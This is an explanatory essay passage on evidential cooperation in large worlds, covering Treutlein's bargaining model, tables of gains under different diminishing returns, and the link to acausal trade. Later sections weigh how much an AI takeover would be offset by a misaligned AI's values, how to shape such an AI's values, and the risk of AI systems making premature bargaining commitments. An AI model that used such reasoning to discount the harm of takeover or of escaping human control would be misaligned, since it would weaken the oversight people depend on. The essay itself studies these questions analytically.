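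*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) offers a more promising idea for ECL. It uses a graph to specify which players' choices depend on one another, giving an equilibrium concept between Nash and dependency equilibria. Someone who knew which civilisations' choices were linked could use such a graph to rule out many possible beliefs.

### How quickly doubt reduces the gains

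Suppose there are two types with equal resources, and both assign the same probability to any other player being of the other type. Suppose also that the universe is large and the players choose the Nash bargaining solution, with the default as the disagreement point. Treutlein works out formulas for two kinds of diminishing returns, where utility is either the square root or the logarithm of the resources spent on a goal.

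The figures below are calculated from Treutlein's formulas. Each gain is a percentage of what a player expects under the default, and the logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources per player.

| Belief in the other type | Square root: share of resources given | Square root: gain | Logarithm: share of resources given | Logarithm: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
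| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, a player who thinks the other type is rarer expects to gain less, both because they expect fewer partners and because each partner gives less. When the probability they assign to the other type is small, the gain is roughly half the square of that probability, so halving the probability cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein credits this "double decrease" to Stuart Armstrong, who had found it in a toy model of acausal trade between agents unsure of each other's existence.

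Logarithmic returns largely remove the second reduction. When each type assigns the other a 10 percent probability, each spends a tenth of its resources on the other's goals. That tenth, a hundred million units out of a billion, produces 89 percent as much utility as the full billion would, and giving it up lowers the giver's own utility by only about 0.5 percent. A partner's help is therefore almost as valuable as before, and the gain falls mainly because there are fewer partners. With square-root returns, a partner gives only 1.2 percent of its resources, which produce 11 percent as much utility as the whole amount would.

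Treutlein takes the logarithmic case from Drexler's (2018) talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which considers how competition for resources would change if technology made them a thousand times more plentiful. Suppose two parties start with half a unit each. If the total grows by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of it, the other falls to 0.15 units. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party with 10 percent has 100 units, or 200 times what it started with. With logarithmic utility, taking everything is then only slightly better than taking a fair share, and trying to take everything risks a conflict. Drexler called the region of outcomes in which all parties gain enormously "Paretotopia".

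The percentages in the table depend on where one sets the zero of each utility function and on how many resources there are. With 100 units instead of a billion, the logarithmic gains are 70, 17 and 3.3 percent. Absolute gains don't depend on the zero, and they show the same pattern. As the belief in the other type falls from 50 to 10 percent, the absolute gain shrinks about 37-fold with square-root returns, but only about 5.5-fold with logarithmic returns and a billion units. Neither curve is based on evidence about what real civilisations value.

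A rare type can still gain substantially from trade if everyone agrees on how rare it is. In another square-root example, both types believe that three quarters of the other players are type 1 and one quarter are type 2. Treutlein weights the types in the bargaining by their prior probabilities, so that splitting one type into two identical types doesn't change the outcome. Type 1's expected utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2's from 0.25 to about 0.39, gains of roughly 23 and 55 percent. If each type instead believes that three quarters of the other players share its values, both gain only 5.4 percent, because each puts a low value on what the other type can do for it and so both give less.

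### Doubt about how others decide

Some civilisations may not reason superrationally, or may reason too differently from us for our choices to be evidence about theirs. Treutlein divides each type into cooperators and everyone else, and assumes that the others' actions are independent of what the cooperators do, so the others' contributions don't affect a cooperator's decision. The model then multiplies the belief in each type by the chance that a player of that type is a cooperator.

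In a large multiverse, the chance that a player is a cooperator doesn't affect the terms of trade if it is the same for every type. It matters a lot if we think that those who share our values are more likely to reason as we do. Suppose the two types are equally common, and each believes that all players of its own type are cooperators but only a third of the other type are. The weights are then one half and one sixth, a ratio of three to one, which is the same as giving the other type a probability of 25 percent. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41 percent to 5.4 percent.

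Treutlein admits that assuming independence is not entirely realistic. A cooperator might, for instance, take its own cooperation as a sign that the non-cooperators are more likely to act selfishly. That would make cooperating less attractive than it would be with the lower weights alone.

### What the common prior hides

To find a compromise, a player has to know what the other types expect to gain, which depends on what they believe. The player can work out those beliefs from the common prior. If two types are equally likely under that prior, they must assign each other the same probability, so a player of one type can infer the other type's belief from its own.

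Real civilisations may not start from a common prior. For example, we might think that half of all civilisations value knowledge, while those civilisations have never considered that anyone might have values like ours. They would then expect nothing from us and have no reason to help us. If we knew this, we would have no reason to help them either, however common we thought they were. Treutlein warns that dropping the common prior could reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis", and leaves open how to assign beliefs to other players without it.

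Dependency equilibria require still more agreement, because all players must hold the same belief about how everyone's actions are linked. Treutlein considers this requirement too strong unless something makes their beliefs agree, such as repeated contact or the ability to simulate one another. Civilisations in separate universes have no contact, and humans cannot simulate aliens.

The model also assumes far more players than types. If there were a million players and nearly a million types, all with different values, a player might expect only about one other player of any given type. The benefit it produced for itself would then matter again, even in an enormous multiverse, and the situation could resemble a game with only a few players. In Treutlein's prisoner's dilemma with only two players, both should defect even when their choices are perfectly correlated.

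## What follows for acausal trade and AI values

ECL resembles acausal trade, in which agents without causal contact cooperate by modelling one another in detail. Suppose Alice predicts that Bob will protect forests for her if and only if he predicts that she will make paintings for him. Alice then has a reason to paint. In ECL, Alice relies on the similarity of their reasoning instead of working out how Bob would respond to her.

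Acausal trade and ECL require different information. In the discussion below the FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a co-author notes that acausal traders usually want to verify that the other side is cooperating, whereas agents in ECL don't need to. Learning about the other agents may even do harm, because once Alice knows what Bob does, her own choice is no longer evidence about it. The same co-author admits to being confused about exactly how the two ideas are related.

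Treutlein sees no principled line between them. Alice can't predict what Bob, a similar reasoner, will do before she decides, because what she should believe about him depends on her decision. A reader of the FAQ made a related point about two agents who have always decided alike. If you take up ECL and the other agent doesn't, your past similarity may tell you little about what it will do. You would have to ask whether its reasoning about ECL reaches the same conclusion as yours, which is already close to simulating it. The FAQ's author replied that ECL doesn't strictly need any of this. In principle, you could do ECL with a rock if your action were somehow evidence about whether the rock will fall, but you couldn't bargain with it.

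Two agents' decisions can be correlated even if neither agent models the other, but an agent needs some reason to believe in the correlation. If the other agent is an alien, that probably means modelling how the alien thinks. Treutlein suggests that humans might manage ECL, while probably only superhuman AI could manage acausal trade by simulation. Treutlein also gives the parallel between ECL and acausal trade as one reason for applying bargaining theory to agents who never bargain.

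### Promoting your own values

Oesterheld argued that ECL could make some kinds of moral advocacy pointless. Campaigning for your own values is evidence that agents elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the efforts may cancel out.

Suppose a supporter of value system A can either campaign, which moves 1 unit of influence from B's supporters to A's, or work on a problem that both sides care about, which is worth half a unit to each. If only this planet mattered, A's supporter should campaign. But a supporter of B on another planet faces the same choice. If the two always choose alike, campaigning brings A no net gain, because A gains 1 unit here and loses 1 there, while working on the shared problem brings A half a unit on each planet.

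Finnveden makes this argument in *Implications of ECL* and adds that the answer depends on *r*, the amount of evidence your choice gives about B's supporters divided by the amount it gives about A's. If the two groups are equally large, campaigning is worth 1 − *r* to A and working on the shared problem is worth 0.5 + 0.5*r*, so the shared problem is the better choice if *r* is more than one third.

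Finnveden doesn't think this matters much in practice at the moment. The contests that could shape the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, are not mainly about what Finnveden calls universe-wide values, under which a large enough effect on distant regions would outweigh any effect nearby. Finnveden sees a better application among people who care most about the very long-run future, some of whom want above all to bring about good things and others to prevent suffering. ECL gives them a reason to take easy opportunities to help each other, and to give slightly more weight to their skills than they otherwise would, relative to which side they are on, when choosing their work.

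ECL may also favour concerns that are common across the universe. Many people's idea of a good future is complicated and specific to humans, but many aliens might agree with them that suffering is bad. Suppose ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, but your choices are only half as much evidence about what the larger group does. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to pursuing that good future. Finnveden calls this the least thought-out item on the list.

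The same reasoning could apply within a single civilisation. In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Suppose a galaxy of your own simulations is worth 1,000 units to you, and a galaxy of flourishing civilisations is worth 1 unit to you no matter who owns it. Each person gets 1,000 units if everyone chooses simulations and a million if everyone chooses civilisations. Choosing civilisations is worthwhile if it makes every other owner 0.1 percentage points more likely to do the same.

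This case is much easier than the one in Treutlein's model. Your neighbours' simulations are worth nothing to you, so you lose nothing when people like you give theirs up. The owners also agree about what the shared good is, so nobody has to guess at alien values. Forethought tentatively concludes that it would be good to encourage ECL, spread power widely and get better at coordinating.

### AI systems and their values

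Treutlein also argues that if the gains from ECL are vast, it becomes more important that AI systems share the views on decision theory that humans would reach on reflection. An AI system that considered only what its actions cause would pass up these gains. Finnveden argues that later decision-makers matter more for ECL than we do, because they will know far more about which values exist elsewhere and will be deciding how to use the resources of whole galaxies.

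Finnveden also considers whether we should give some weight to the values of misaligned AIs (AIs with values very different from what their makers intended). The argument is that if we promote the values of distant misaligned AIs, this is evidence that they promote ours. This requires that these AIs care about what happens far away, that they are willing to act on ECL themselves, and that our choices are evidence about theirs. Finnveden is unsure about the last condition, because AIs probably differ from us more than evolved aliens do, both in their minds and in the decisions they face.

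*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also points out that a distant superintelligence might already know all our actions. It then could not treat its own choice as evidence about what we do, so it would lack this reason to help us. It might still help if it followed the policy it would have chosen before learning about us, an approach called updatelessness.

Evidence that runs in only one direction also affects whom an agent should help. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. The FAQ's tentative answer is that Alice should help Charlie, even though her choice is evidence about Bob's. If she helps the agent whose choice is evidence about her own, that is evidence that Bob will do the same, and for Bob that agent is Alice.

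If the conditions do hold, an AI takeover becomes slightly less bad, because the AI would promote values that distant cooperators share. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 to us and a takeover is worth 0 before accounting for ECL. If ECL gives such an AI's values a weight of *w*, and the probability that the AI has the right kind of values is *f*, then preventing the takeover is worth roughly 1 − *wf*. Finnveden would be surprised if *w* were more than one half, so preventing a takeover keeps at least half its value even if *f* is 1. If *w* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.3, it keeps 94 percent. ECL therefore gives no serious reason to worry less about alignment.

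Finnveden makes a similar estimate for human extinction from causes other than AI. If we died out, alien civilisations might eventually settle about two thirds of the space we would have reached first. Finnveden thinks there may be only a one-in-three chance that intelligent life would fail to evolve again on Earth. On these estimates, about a ninth of the space would stay empty in expectation. So even someone who went from ignoring alien values to caring about them as much as their own would value preventing extinction at most about ten times less. Finnveden expects the actual reduction to be less than a factor of two.

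Shaping how a misaligned AI would behave seems more promising. Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* suggests trying to avoid values that make dealings with others go badly, such as spite or an unwillingness to compromise. One of the FAQ's authors suggests making it likelier that a misaligned AI's values have diminishing returns. Treutlein's examples support this, since the gains hold up much better when returns diminish quickly. An AI that practised ECL might also leave us a solar system to live in, but only if somebody far away particularly wanted civilisations like ours to survive.

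*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* collects three guesses about how much ECL matters:

- Finnveden thinks it makes work on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. This doesn't say how valuable such work was to begin with.
- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, puts the value of learning what ECL recommends, and whether anyone could implement it, at 5 to 10 percent of the value of learning the answers about alignment.
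- Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL is worth about as much as multiplying the resources of correlated agents who share one's values by 1.5 to 5.

None of these figures comes from Treutlein's model, but its toy examples can be expressed in Oesterheld's terms. With two equally common types and square-root returns, each type gains 41 percent, which is equivalent to doubling its resources. If each type assigns the other a probability of only 25 percent, the gain is equivalent to about 11 percent more resources. With logarithmic returns, equal beliefs and a billion units per player, the gain is equivalent to multiplying each player's resources by 250 million. A guess of 1.5 to 5 therefore depends on assumptions about diminishing returns for which there is hardly any evidence.

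Treutlein warns in a footnote that promoting ECL could backfire by making other risks from advanced AI worse. Finnveden describes how people or AI systems thinking about these subjects might rush into commitments to improve their bargaining position, or learn things about other agents too early and so lose influence over those agents. It might therefore be better to keep early AI systems away from the subject until they and we are more competent. Finnveden adds that ECL could also discourage such commitments, because they are uncooperative. One reader of the FAQ thought that humans are unlikely to solve decision theory in time, and that it would be safer to make AI systems good at philosophy and let them work it out. An FAQ author largely agreed, and proposed testing AI systems' decision-theoretic reasoning to find out how their views change with training and scale.

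### Do our choices tell us about agents with other values?

All these conclusions except the one about public goods require our choices to be evidence about agents who want different things. Finnveden argues that they are, because the case for ECL is nearly the same whatever your values are. Someone trying to reduce suffering and someone trying to create happy lives would go through the same steps, so each one's conclusion should be evidence about the other's. But a choice may be especially strong evidence about agents who closely resemble the chooser, and shared values may be part of that resemblance. Weighing both points, Finnveden guesses that our choices are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with other values as about people who share ours. If so, we should care at least 10 percent as much about those other values as about our own.

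If a player's choice were only a tenth as much evidence about other types as about its own, Treutlein's model would leave room for only modest gains. The model can include such doubts about similarity by lowering the weight on the other types. With two equally common types, the weights would be one half and one twentieth, which is the same as believing that only one player in eleven belongs to the other type. With square-root returns, the gain falls from 41 percent to 0.5 percent. With logarithmic returns and a billion units, it falls from 93 percent to 8.4 percent. In a large multiverse, help would have to be worth at least ten times what the helper gives up.

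In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too. DiGiovanni also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still decide differently, as DiGiovanni points out about bargaining AI systems in *Taboo "equilibrium"*. Two such systems might both accept EDT but describe their problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts when exact calculation is too hard. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, and expects only agents in the same cluster to be able to predict each other accurately from similarity alone.

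Values could easily be similar within these clusters and differ between them. When two minds work alike in such detail, the most likely reason is that similar histories shaped them, and those histories would probably have given them similar values too. Agents with unrelated histories may sometimes come to think the same way, but the more detailed the resemblance has to be, the rarer this will be. A larger universe doesn't make it less rare, because it adds more agents of every kind.

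The best reply is that agents don't need to resemble each other in detail if the decision is simple enough. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that very different agents could all face the same general choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who does ECL. If they all see it that way, it doesn't matter that one later plants forests and another builds computers.

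A reader of the FAQ objected that intending to do something doesn't bind your future self to do it. When you later have to make a sacrifice, your choice may be evidence about what agents in similar circumstances do, but not about everyone who once considered the general commitment. You could try to change your values, perhaps by spending time among people with different ones, but this might be hard to undo if the argument turned out to be confused. Treutlein's model avoids the problem by assuming that every agent makes one binding decision. This assumption is more natural for an AI system that can rewrite itself than for a person.

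To change their priorities sensibly, someone who accepts the reply would still need some idea of which values their correlated agents hold, how common each is and what would serve them. The FAQ recommends leaving these details to the future and concentrating on things that many kinds of agents would welcome, such as more cooperative AI systems. This requires much less knowledge of alien values, but it doesn't make our choices stronger evidence about the agents who hold them.

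It may also be impossible to check how strong the correlation is. If you cooperate, you might eventually learn what another civilisation did, but you will never learn what it would have done if you had defected. Suppose an AI system decides against a commitment because it wrongly predicts that a second system would respond badly. It never observes how the second system would have responded, so it can keep making the same mistake. Two reasoners could agree on every fact they can test and still disagree about how strongly their choices correlate with those of others.

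This is a serious problem for dependency equilibria, which require all players to share beliefs of this kind, even about actions that nobody takes. Powerful reasoners might still converge if the methods that best predict things they can check also lead them to the same views about things they can't. But that is a further assumption, and human researchers who have thought about ECL for years still disagree about how strong the correlations are.
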